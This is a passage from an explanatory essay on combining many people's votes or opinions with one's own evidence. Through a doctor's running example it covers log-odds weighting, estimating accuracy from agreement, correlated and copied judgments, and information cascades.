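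The doctor can combine the model's result directly with her own test. Three yes votes out of ten give a probability of 0.113, or odds of 0.128. Multiplying these odds by her test's likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 0.51, so the probability of the condition is 0.34. The margin rule with the mean of the range, 0.75, would have given a probability of 0.05. The mean is a bad summary here because the colleagues all have the same unknown accuracy.

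### Whether the group is better than chance

Votes are evidence in Romeijn and Atkinson's model only because of the assumption that jurors do better than chance. If their accuracy were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a ten-to-nothing vote to convict would fit good jurors and a guilty defendant exactly as well as terrible jurors and an innocent one, and every vote would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

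Goodin and Estlund make this point about elections. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40, and people voted independently with equal accuracy, then that accuracy must be close to 0.60 or close to 0.40, but the count doesn't show which. They suggest that this explains why landslides are more persuasive than narrow wins. A voter who rejects a 70 to 30 result has to believe that people are right only about 30% of the time, which is hard for anyone inclined to think well of their fellow citizens. They could easily believe a figure of 49.9%, which would be enough to reject a very narrow result.

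This limits how much evidence a vote can provide. Suppose nine questions in ten are ordinary, with an accuracy of 0.8, and one in ten is misleading, with an accuracy of 0.2. The doctor can't tell which kind she has. A single yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or 2.8. Ten unanimous yes votes have a likelihood ratio of 9, and so do a thousand. By then she knows that either H is true and the question is ordinary, or H is false and the question is misleading, and more votes can't distinguish these cases. The margin rule with the mean accuracy of 0.74 would give the ten yes votes a likelihood ratio of about 35,000.

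I expect most real groups to have a ceiling like this, and it may well be the most important thing to estimate when a large group is nearly unanimous.

### The reply from known accuracy

List's theorem that only the margin matters still holds, because it applies when the court already knows the jurors' accuracy. Romeijn and Atkinson accept this. They calculate that a 10 to 0 vote is unsurprising only if the jurors' accuracy is at least 0.786, and a 56 to 44 vote only if it is at most 0.606. A court certain that both juries had the same accuracy would therefore have to conclude that it had witnessed "a freak accident", and then go by the margin.

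In *What is special about the proportion?*, List (2003) also asks when the share of votes alone would determine the probability of guilt, with accuracy still known. This happens only if accuracy falls as the jury grows, so that the weight of each vote is inversely proportional to the number of jurors. If jurors in a jury of 12 had an accuracy of 0.6, those in a jury of 120 would need an accuracy of 0.51. Condorcet's jury theorem would then fail, because adding jurors would no longer make a correct majority nearly certain. List calls the condition highly special but doesn't say whether real juries meet it.

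The reply helps only a court that knows the accuracy very well. Suppose the court knows that all the jurors share the same accuracy, which is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65. The margin rule at 0.6 gives any margin of ten a likelihood ratio of 58. The correct figure is 43 for a vote of 10 to 0 and 8 for a vote of 55 to 45. A rough figure for p therefore causes a tolerable error in a small group, but it can make the likelihood ratio badly wrong in a large, closely divided one.

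### (Yes votes + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession, which also has a good claim to the name "Bayesian", gives much more cautious answers. It sets the probability of H at (yes votes + 1) / (total votes + 2), so three yes votes out of ten give 4/12, or 0.33.

To derive the formula, let θ be the probability that H is true, and assume that each person says yes with that same probability θ, independently of the others. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 before the vote, its distribution after the vote is the same beta curve as in Romeijn and Atkinson's model, and the formula gives the curve's mean. Romeijn and Atkinson instead use the area under the curve where θ is above one half. For a vote of 56 to 44, the mean is 0.56 and the area is 0.88.

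| Vote (yes–no) | Margin rule, accuracy 0.6 | Shared accuracy, anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | (Yes + 1)/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10–0 | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.92 |
| 56–44 | 0.992 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 60–40 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 507–493 | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

(All three columns start from an even prior and leave out private evidence.)

The mean of the curve is the probability that the next person will say yes. If 60% of a very large group say yes, that probability is 60%, and more votes only make the figure more precise. The fixed-accuracy rule gives the probability that H is true, which soon approaches certainty if a steady 60% of independent people with an accuracy of 0.6 say yes. The two probabilities are equal only if the share of people who say yes matches how often yes is the true answer, so that yes is true for 60% of the questions on which 60% of people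 say yes. That may hold for some sets of questions, and anyone with a record of past polls and the true answers can check it, but it doesn't follow from people being right 60% of the time.

### When the doctor knows who said what

So far the doctor has had only a count. If she knows who voted which way and how accurate each person is, she should weight each vote by ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), where p_i is that person's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who showed that, for independent voters and an even prior, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. If the prior is uneven or she has private evidence, she adds those terms to the sum as before.

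Suppose one of her ten colleagues is an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.197, and the other nine each have an accuracy of 0.6 and a weight of 0.405. It then takes six of the other colleagues to outvote the expert. The vote is again three to seven. If the expert is one of the three who said yes, the votes add 2.197 + 2 × 0.405 − 7 × 0.405 = 0.17 to the log-odds, and with her test the condition has a probability of 0.83. If the expert is one of the seven who said no, the probability is 0.12.

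### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When nobody ever finds out who was right, the doctor has to fall back on how often people agree with one another. If two people have accuracies p_1 and p_2 and make unrelated mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2)

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses this expression for judges who rate experts by how often they expect to agree with them. Fallible judges rate good experts too low this way. A judge with an accuracy of 0.8 agrees with an expert whose accuracy is 0.9 only 74% of the time, and so gives the expert a weight of 1.05 instead of 2.20.

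With three people, we can correct for this. A person with accuracy p has an edge over chance of a = 2p − 1, so an accuracy of 0.9 is an edge of 0.8. Doubling the rate at which two people agree and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges. If colleagues A and B agree on 74% of patients, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, the products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. So A has an edge of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The same method gives accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C.

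But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same pattern of agreement, so the doctor again has to assume that her colleagues are better than chance. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which combines human and machine decisions, sets the same condition for using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, extends the idea to many judges, and to judges who lean toward one answer. It can start by using the majority's answers as a provisional answer key. It scores each judge against that key, then uses the scores to weight the votes and estimate the probability of each answer. It scores the judges again against these probabilities and repeats the process until the figures stop changing.

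Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, apply similar ideas to language models. One of their methods looks for the set of accuracies that best reproduces how often the models agree. Another builds a provisional answer key from the pattern of agreement and scores the models against it. Both then use the log-odds weights, or, for questions with K options, ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)]. With four models from 2024, the two methods gave the same overall results:

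| Task | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of two answers people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions with four options | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting which mothers will drop out of a health phone service | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small because these four models are about equally good on most of the tasks, and the best weights for equally accurate voters are equal. Groups that included weaker models sometimes gained much more, up to 14 percentage points.

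Ai and colleagues also selected 13,886 exam questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17% of these right and the estimated weights got 25%, the same as random guessing among four options. A model's average accuracy over a whole exam is the wrong figure to use for questions on which several models make the same mistake, and Ai and colleagues needed the answer key to find those questions.

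## Checking whether the judgments are independent

The log-odds rule needs the colleagues' votes to be independent, given the truth, both of one another and of the doctor's own evidence. If ten colleagues all read the same blurred scan and the doctor has only a blood test, the votes are independent of her evidence but not of one another. If each colleague instead ran a separate test and the doctor has seen all ten results, the votes are independent of one another but not of her evidence, because she has already counted the results behind them.

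In the folder case, she can just leave the votes out. The scan case is harder because the votes are evidence, but weaker evidence than the rule assumes.

### What agreement shows

Accurate people often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated, so agreement alone is not a sign of copying. Ten independent colleagues who are each right 95% of the time will be unanimous 60% of the time.

The doctor should check whether her colleagues make mistakes together more often than chance would predict. Suppose she has records of 100 patients who had the condition, and two colleagues each recognised it in 80 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed it in about 4 patients. If both missed it in 12, the correlation between their votes is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Because the expected number of shared mistakes is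 small, she can't rule out a moderate correlation from a short record.

She should make the same check separately for patients without the condition. If she pools the two groups, a shared tendency to favor one answer can look like dependence. For example, if half the patients have the condition, two colleagues who each have a hit rate of 0.9 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.6, and whose votes are independent given the truth, will both be right on 58.5% of patients. Squaring their overall accuracy of 0.75 would predict only about 56%.

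To check whether the votes are independent of her own test, she can take past patients who had the condition and compare the votes on those who tested positive with those on patients who tested negative. If colleagues said yes more often when the test was positive, they had probably seen the result, or something that affects it. She has to repeat the comparison for patients without the condition.

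The colleagues' judgments may be dependent even if they have never spoken to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but voters still share evidence, training, concepts and even the heat of the room. Any of these can lead several people to make the same mistake.

Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) gives an extreme example. One person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The one person says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Even if each of the millions discovered their method alone, they were certain to give the same answer, so their answers together are no stronger evidence than the one person's. An onlooker should therefore think the two answers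 equally likely.

When people's evidence partly overlaps, early decisions can mislead an onlooker. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers*, modelled identical agents who start without bias and never communicate. At each step, either all the agents see the same observation or each sees a different one, and an agent decides when its evidence is strong enough. The first to decide is less accurate than an agent deciding alone, and early deciders can be as much as 20% less accurate than late ones. The others' indecision is evidence against the first decision, because if they have seen the same shared observations and still haven't decided, their private observations probably point the other way. A majority vote among the early deciders helps only a little.

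### Four kinds of independence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, represent the influences on people's opinions as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A common cause is anything from which a path of arrows leads to two or more opinions. They then distinguish four kinds of independence, according to what one holds fixed. As long as nobody's opinion influences anyone else's, each kind holds under the following condition:

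| What is held fixed | Condition that guarantees independence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The opinions have no common causes |
| The truth | The truth is the only common cause |
| All common causes | None needed |
| All common causes and the truth | The truth is not a joint effect of different people's opinions or private evidence |

The log-odds rule needs the judgments to be independent given the truth. The two friends who text about the rain meet this condition, because only the weather influences both of their answers. But anything else that influences two or more opinions can break it. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's diagrams, sunshine makes every juror more lenient, so even if we know the defendant is innocent, one vote of "innocent" makes another more likely. In another, the truth affects the jurors only through a trace it leaves, such as fingerprints, and they all see the same trace.

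Opinions can be evidence of the truth without being caused by it, if the two share a cause. Suppose the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase makes them think the defendant is guilty, and it also made the poisoning easier to commit. Their votes are evidence of guilt only because they are evidence of the purchase, so they add nothing for someone who already knows about the purchase.

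Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that independence given the truth alone requires rather special circumstances. Their remedy is to hold the common causes fixed as well. If C is a common cause with several possible values c, the doctor can compute

P(V|H) = sum over c of P(c|H) × P(first vote|H, c) × … × P(last vote|H, c)

and do the same for not-H. The ratio of the two sums replaces the margin term in the rule. She has already met one case of this calculation, in which the scan was either clear or hopeless.

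Holding the truth fixed can create dependence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an intelligence agency that knows two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. A different agent watches each house, and the agents can't contact each other. Suppose each suspect leaves at noon on half of all days, independently of the other, and each agent predicts a meeting whenever their own suspect leaves. The predictions are independent if the truth is not held fixed. But on days without a meeting, if one suspect leaves, the other must have stayed home, so the predictions are not independent given the truth.

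The agency would underrate its agents if it used the log-odds rule. A meeting has a prior probability of one quarter, and each agent is right on three quarters of days. The rule would multiply the prior odds of 1/3 by 3 for each agent who predicts a meeting, so two such predictions would give odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. But the meeting is certain when both agents predict it, because both suspects have left home.

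The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dilemma that common causes create for jury theorems. Holding more common causes fixed makes it more plausible that the votes are independent, but less plausible that voters always do better than chance, because some combinations of causes, such as a set of witnesses who are all lying, make most voters wrong. Even a very large majority is therefore only about as reliable as the evidence and circumstances its members share. The doctor averages over the values of the common cause, so she needs to know how probable each value is, but her colleagues don't have to do better than chance under every one.

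### Five colleagues who read one report

Suppose the doctor and five colleagues have all read the same laboratory report, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient has the condition. Each colleague's vote matches the report with probability 0.9, whether or not the report is right. The prior odds are even, the report is positive, and all five colleagues vote yes.

A colleague is right if they follow a correct report or go against a wrong one, so each has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. This figure is correct, and the doctor might find it in her colleagues' records. The rule then gives

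0 + 1.386 + 5 × 1.046 = 6.616

which is a probability of 0.999. The right answer is 0.8. Once the doctor has read the report, the probability of five yes votes is 0.9^5 both for patients with the condition and for patients without it, so the votes have a likelihood ratio of 1. If all five colleagues had voted *no*, the answer would still be 0.8, because their departures from the report would be unrelated to the truth. The rule would have given 0.02.

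Both independence conditions fail here. If the doctor has not read the report, only the independence of the votes from one another fails, and the votes do tell her something, since they show what the report probably said. For a margin of m votes in favour, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 × 9^m + 0.2) / (0.2 × 9^m + 0.8)

| Unanimous yes votes | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio if all read one report |
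|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.82 |
| 3 | 23 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 187 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 34,900 | 4.00 |

Asking a second colleague helps a little, because the first may have gone against the report. After asking three, the doctor is nearly certain what the report says, but the report is only worth 4 to 1. When people learn about the truth only through shared evidence, their combined votes can never be stronger than that evidence would be if seen directly.

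In practice, colleagues usually combine shared evidence with some of their own. If they give probabilities, the doctor can remove the shared part the same way she would remove a shared prior. Suppose she has read the report, which gives her odds of 4 for the condition. Two colleagues have also read it, and each has examined the patient, with independent findings that multiply the odds by 3. Each colleague therefore reports odds of 4 × 3 = 12. The doctor divides each figure by the report's 4 and multiplies her own odds by the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, a probability of 0.97. She can't do this if her colleagues give only yes-or-no votes, because she doesn't know how much the report contributed to each vote.

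### Ten votes that may be one

Often the doctor doesn't know whether people have copied. Suppose each of ten colleagues has an accuracy of 0.7. With probability 0.8 they judged independently, and with probability 0.2 all ten are repeating a single judgment. If all ten say yes, the likelihood ratio is

(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7^10) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3^10) = 2.7

The rule would multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)^10, or 4,784. Ten independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time will all be right less than 3% of the time, while copiers always agree. The ten yes votes therefore raise the probability of copying from 0.2 to about 0.9, and they give the doctor little more evidence than one person's opinion would.

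If the colleagues had copied, they would all have given the same answer. A vote of nine yes to one no therefore proves that they judged independently, so it has its full likelihood ratio of 879.

| Vote (yes–no) | Certainly independent | 20% chance that all repeat one judgment | The same, but each copier slips 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 4,784 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 9–1 | 879 | 879 | 7.4 |
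| 8–2 | 161 | 161 | 35 |
| 7–3 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 6–4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The jump from 2.7 to 879 depends on copiers never making a mistake. In the last column, each copier gives the opposite answer 5% of the time, so one dissenter no longer rules out copying, and a vote of eight to two is the strongest evidence. The doctor shouldn't put much trust in exactly which vote is strongest, but in both models a six-to-four vote is better evidence than a unanimous one.

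Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from a unanimous vote. If any copying is exact, a 1% probability of copying reduces the likelihood ratio of ten yes votes from 4,784 to 12. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a nine-to-one vote if the probability of copying is above about one in 11,000. Few people could honestly claim that the probability is lower than that for a group of colleagues.

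In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed the same effect in police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses to a staged crime tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses recognised a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and Gunn and colleagues estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

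Starting from a prior probability of 0.5, the probability of guilt peaks at about 0.94 with three unanimous witnesses and then falls, reaching about 0.52 with thirteen. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

In this model the probability of guilt falls back toward the prior, because a biased line-up provides no information about the suspect. In the copying model it doesn't fall that far, because the copied judgment is still right 70% of the time. Gunn and colleagues also consider a failure that makes each observation less informative but not useless. The probability then falls as the failure becomes apparent, but rises again as more of the weak evidence comes in.

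Gunn and colleagues connect their result with a rule in the Talmud that if the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, unanimously condemned a defendant, the defendant went free. In their model of a court of 23 judges, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence of guilt than one with some dissent, and they say the rule has a sound statistical basis. But the passage they quote gives a different reason, which is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. They also acknowledge that real judges discuss cases with one another, so the curves from their model are only a rough guide.

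A record of past votes is the best check for hidden copying. Ten colleagues with an accuracy of 0.7 should be unanimous in about 3% of cases if they always judge independently, but in about 22% if they copy one another in a fifth of cases. Easy cases can also produce many unanimous votes, because nearly everyone gets them right. The doctor can distinguish the two explanations by checking how often the unanimous votes were wrong. Copiers with an accuracy of 0.7 are wrong together 30% of the time, while ten people judging easy cases independently are almost never all wrong.

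### Sources, common causes and discounts

The simplest fix is to count sources instead of people. If ten colleagues based their opinions on three scans, the doctor can give each scan one vote. To do this, she has to know which scan each colleague relied on. The method also loses some information, because several people's readings of a scan are more reliable together than one person's. In the laboratory report example, counting the five colleagues as one vote gives a likelihood ratio of 2.85 instead of the correct 4.

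Modelling the common cause, as in the calculations for the shared report and the hidden copying, is more accurate, but the doctor then has to list the possible common causes and assign a probability to each value they could take. The calculation omits any cause she hasn't thought of, and in a large group even a rare one can matter more than everything she included.

If she can't name the causes but has a rough idea of the correlation, she can reduce the number of votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied people who each estimate a quantity, with errors that follow a joint normal distribution. If the errors all have the same variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error variance of s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. An average of n* independent estimates has a variance of s²/n*. Setting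 the two equal gives

n* = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, n* approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, ten estimates are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of estimates can be worth more than five. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low".

Experts' opinions can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five kinds of facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. With that correlation, the formula makes the thirteen equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters. This number is probably too low, because the formula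 uses the correlation between *errors*, and forecasts also correlate when they track the truth. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would have a correlation of 1 without making any errors.

Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of the available clues plus random error. Two experts agree more closely if the clues are correlated with one another or if the experts weigh them alike, and the correlation between clues is especially important. Random error makes experts agree less, so a low correlation between their opinions can also come from carelessness and isn't good in itself. The doctor wants accurate colleagues who make different mistakes.

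The doctor can apply the discount to votes by dividing the margin by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the original example, her test is worth 4 to 1, her colleagues have an accuracy of 0.6, and they vote three for her diagnosis and seven against. A correlation of 0.2 shrinks the margin from −4 to −1.43. This raises the probability of the condition from 0.44 to 0.69, so she should keep her diagnosis.

But a correlation between pairs doesn't determine the probability of each possible vote. The model in which all ten people copy one judgment with probability 0.2 also has a correlation of exactly 0.2. For a vote of ten to zero, the discount gives a likelihood ratio of 21, but the correct ratio is 2.7. For nine to one, it gives 11, but the correct ratio is 879. The discount works best when many small influences link people's judgments and none of them can sway the whole group.

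Correlation also limits how reliable a majority can be. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about large juries still holds if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. The share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, where ρ is now that average. If ρ shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so does the variance, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If ρ stays at 0.2, the majority may never become that reliable. For example, if the members judge independently four times in five and all copy a single judgment of accuracy 0.7 the other time, the majority in a large group is right only 94% of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7).

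An agent may know how accurate each source is but not how their errors are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) examines which strategy gives such an agent the best guaranteed payoff under any possible correlation. With two possible truths and two possible actions, the agent can achieve this by using one source and ignoring the others. A doctor with a test of accuracy 0.8 and ten colleagues of accuracy 0.6 would rely on the test alone, however her colleagues voted. This is too cautious for most purposes, because people who know something about how their colleagues work can usually rule out the worst case. But it shows why trusting a single good test over a crowd whose connections can't be traced can be reasonable, even though it sometimes looks stubborn.

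### Whether a follower's opinion counts

Philosophers have asked whether a person who takes an opinion from someone else adds any support to it. Kelly stated the usual view in 2010: "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." Elga called a similar principle completely uncontroversial. Jennifer Lackey disputed the usual view in 2013, and Barnett defends it against her.

Barnett's main example is a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it from her. Lackey argues that whether Chad's agreement adds support depends on how he decided to copy. If he checked Beth's reasoning or considered whether she is reliable, his agreement adds support. If he would have copied anyone, it adds nothing, but then he is not thinking rationally and isn't Beth's peer. On Lackey's view, then, depending on someone else's opinion never makes a true peer's opinion worthless.

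Barnett replies that this depends on what "peer" means. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, a blind copier is the peer of the person he copies. The chicken example works even if peers must be equally rational. The millions who judge by the strut are all reasonable people using a good method, but the second million's judgments add nothing to the first million's.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on who counts as a peer. Once the agent knows Beth's answer, Chad's agreement multiplies the odds that her answer is correct by the probability that he would agree if she were right, divided by the probability that he would agree if she were wrong. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds that she is correct are 5 to 1 before the agent learns Chad's answer. The table applies this to several of Barnett's cases.

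| How Chad arrives at his answer | Agrees if Beth is right | Agrees if Beth is wrong | Odds multiply by | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Rolls a die, reverses Beth's answer on a six and copies it otherwise | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Copies, but first finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Works independently, with the same accuracy | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 0.96 |
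| Has the same accuracy, but never makes the same mistake as Beth | 4/5 | 0 | no limit | 1 |

A follower who checks a judgment adds evidence, as Lackey argues, but one who merely repeats it adds none, as Kelly argues. The last row also shows that dependence can make two people's agreement stronger evidence than if they were independent. This can happen when they have complementary skills and so rarely make the same mistake.

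On Barnett's account, an opinion is completely dependent on another, and so adds nothing to it, if one could have predicted it with certainty from the other. Chad, the die-roller, is an awkward case. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty from Beth's, and he is right more often than not, yet his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers. Barnett explains this as a mixture of two defects, dependence on Beth and dependence on an irrelevant die. With the likelihood ratio, the case needs no separate explanation. Chad's answer adds nothing to Beth's if it is equally probable whether she is right or wrong, and this can be true even when nobody can predict his answer from hers.

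This account also covers cases where someone checks a source's reliability before copying it. Suppose Beth is equally likely to be a good source, with an accuracy of 0.9, or a poor one, with an accuracy of 0.5. Her answer is then 70% likely to be right. Chad copies her if he trusts her and otherwise leaves the question blank. He trusts 90% of good sources and 30% of poor ones. If he copies her answer, the probability that she is a good source rises to 0.75, and the probability that her answer is right rises to 0.8. But if the agent already knew that Chad trusted Beth, seeing him copy her would add nothing. As Barnett points out, the support comes from Chad's assessment of Beth, and would exist even if he had been ill and missed the exam.

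The same calculation applies when one person persuades another. Suppose Beth thinks of an argument and convinces Chad. Anna is as reliable as Beth and has an argument for the opposite conclusion, but she hasn't tried it on anyone. Barnett asks how likely Chad was to accept Beth's argument if it was good and if it was bad. If those probabilities are 90% and 45%, and good arguments lead to true conclusions and bad ones to false conclusions, Chad's agreement doubles the odds that Beth is right. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted any argument from her, the two of them together count for no more than Anna.

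## When peers have seen one another's answers

Chad had seen only one answer before he gave his own, but the tenth doctor to speak in a case conference may have heard nine. The calculation that worked for Chad extends to longer sequences. It weighs each answer by how probable it was, given the answers the speaker had already heard.

For answers v1 to vn, given in that order, the probability of the whole sequence is

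P(v1, …, vn|H) = P(v1|H) × P(v2|H, v1) × … × P(vn|H, v1, …, vn−1)

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a sequence of answers under H as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one answer given H and the answers before it. This holds whether or not the answers are independent. Dividing the product by the same product for not-H gives the likelihood ratio of the sequence, whose logarithm replaces the margin term in the sum. The log-odds rule leaves the earlier answers out of every factor, as if each speaker had heard nothing. When a speaker has heard others say yes, another yes usually has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, because the speaker might well have agreed even if H were false.

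The doctor still adds the weight of her own test, under the same conditions as before.

### Ten yeses with the weight of two

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people who reason perfectly can all end up ignoring their own evidence, which economists call an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version simple enough to work through by hand.

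Suppose ten colleagues answer in turn. The prior is even, and each colleague has a private test that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier answers but not the test results behind them, then gives the more probable answer. In a tie, colleagues go with their own test.

The first colleague reports her test result, so a yes from her is worth 2 to 1. If the second colleague's test is negative, it cancels the first yes, and he says no under the tie rule. His answer therefore reveals his test result, and a second yes brings the odds to 4 to 1. After two yeses, even a negative test only cuts the third colleague's odds to 2 to 1, so she says yes whatever her test shows.

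| Speaker | Says yes if H is true | Says yes if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second, after one yes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Third, after two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tenth, after nine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Ten yeses have a likelihood ratio of 4, where the log-odds rule would give 2^10, or 1,024. From the third speaker on, the colleagues are in the same position as the doctors whose prior was more extreme than their tests were accurate. The earlier answers have given them a prior of 0.8, and a test with an accuracy of 0.67 can't overturn it.

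In this model, people follow their own tests until one side leads by two, and then everyone joins that side. Any majority among the ten, from 6–4 to 10–0, is therefore evidence of exactly 4 to 1 for that side. If three colleagues say yes and seven say no, and the doctor's own test favours the condition by 4 to 1, the two cancel. She should then give the condition a probability of 0.5, whereas the log-odds rule would give 0.2.

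Looking up her colleagues' track records would make the doctor's error worse. The later speakers are right almost 80% of the time because they use the first few answers as well as their own tests. If she used 80% as the accuracy of all ten, the rule would count ten yeses as evidence of more than a million to one.

One cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, however many people join it. If everyone announced their test results instead, a large group would almost certainly be right. Small changes at the start also matter. If the second colleague tossed a coin to break a tie, his yes would be worth only 1.25, and the whole sequence 2.5. If the first colleague's test were slightly more accurate than everyone else's, at 70%, the second would follow her whatever his own test showed, and ten yeses would be worth 2.33. Her greater accuracy would therefore reduce the group's from 80% to 70%.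 Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the judges of the Sanhedrin voted from most junior to most senior, which reduces this kind of influence.

A long cascade can be easy to break. After a hundred yeses, the odds are still only 4 to 1. If someone then publishes one negative test result, the odds drop to 2 to 1, and the next speaker goes back to following her own test.

Banerjee's model differs in that people choose a point on a line and gain only if it is exactly the right one. Some have no information, and the others have a tip that may be worthless. An earlier person's choice might be exactly right, and people gain nothing for being close, so they copy that choice exactly rather than pick a point near it.

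### Evidence of different strengths

Two matching answers are enough to start a cascade only because everyone's test is equally strong. Suppose instead that half the colleagues have a strong test, right 90% of the time, and half have a weak one, right 60% of the time, and nobody knows which kind the others have. The first yes multiplies the odds by 3. The second colleague will then say no only if she has a strong negative test. She says yes with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.55 if it is false, so her yes multiplies the odds by 1.73. The third and fourth yeses do the same, which brings the odds to 15.5 to 1. Even a strong negative test can't overturn those odds, so the cascade begins with the fifth speaker. Ten yeses therefore multiply the odds by only 15.5, whereas the log-odds rule with an accuracy of 0.75 would multiply them by about 59,000.

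In this example a no can be much stronger evidence than a yes. Only a strong negative test makes the second, third or fourth speaker contradict a run of yeses, so a no from any of them counts as 9 to 1 evidence against. After three yeses the odds are 8.95, and a no from the fourth speaker lowers them to 0.99, which means that the single no outweighs the three yeses.

Suppose a dissenter heard everything you have heard, also had some evidence of his own, and concluded no. If you have no evidence of your own, you should also conclude no. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2013) traces the general point to a 2000 paper by Lones Smith and Peter Norman Sørensen, who called it the overturning principle.

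Smith and Sørensen also showed that a wrong consensus may last forever if there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be, because the earlier answers can come to outweigh all of it. If arbitrarily strong evidence sometimes turns up, somebody will eventually overturn a wrong consensus. With a continuous range of evidence, everyone may also end up giving the same answer without a cascade, because each person would have dissented on strong enough evidence but nobody received it.

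Rational people who see one another's choices can take a long time to correct a mistake. Eyster and Rabin imagine doctors who see which drugs earlier doctors prescribed, but not which patients recovered. Patients recover 20% of the time on a good drug and 10% on a bad one. Because there is no limit on how many patients a doctor might treat, some doctors get strong evidence, and rational doctors eventually settle on a good drug. But in one version, an average of 63 doctors try a bad drug that has caught on before one rejects it. If each doctor sees fewer patients, the average is 2,100. A doctor who knows that all these others used the drug should still give it up if it fails her first six patients, because nearly all the others were only following the first doctor.

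### Subtracting an earlier answer

If people report probabilities instead of a bare yes or no, the doctor can often undo the overlap exactly. Suppose A reports her log-odds. B and C each hear A's report, add independent evidence of their own, and report the result, without hearing each other. With the same letters for the three reports, A's evidence is in all three. B + C contains it twice, so the doctor should compute

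B + C − A

This total includes each person's evidence once and their shared prior once. She then adds the weight of her own test. A's report gets a *negative* weight, even though A is honest and as competent as anyone.

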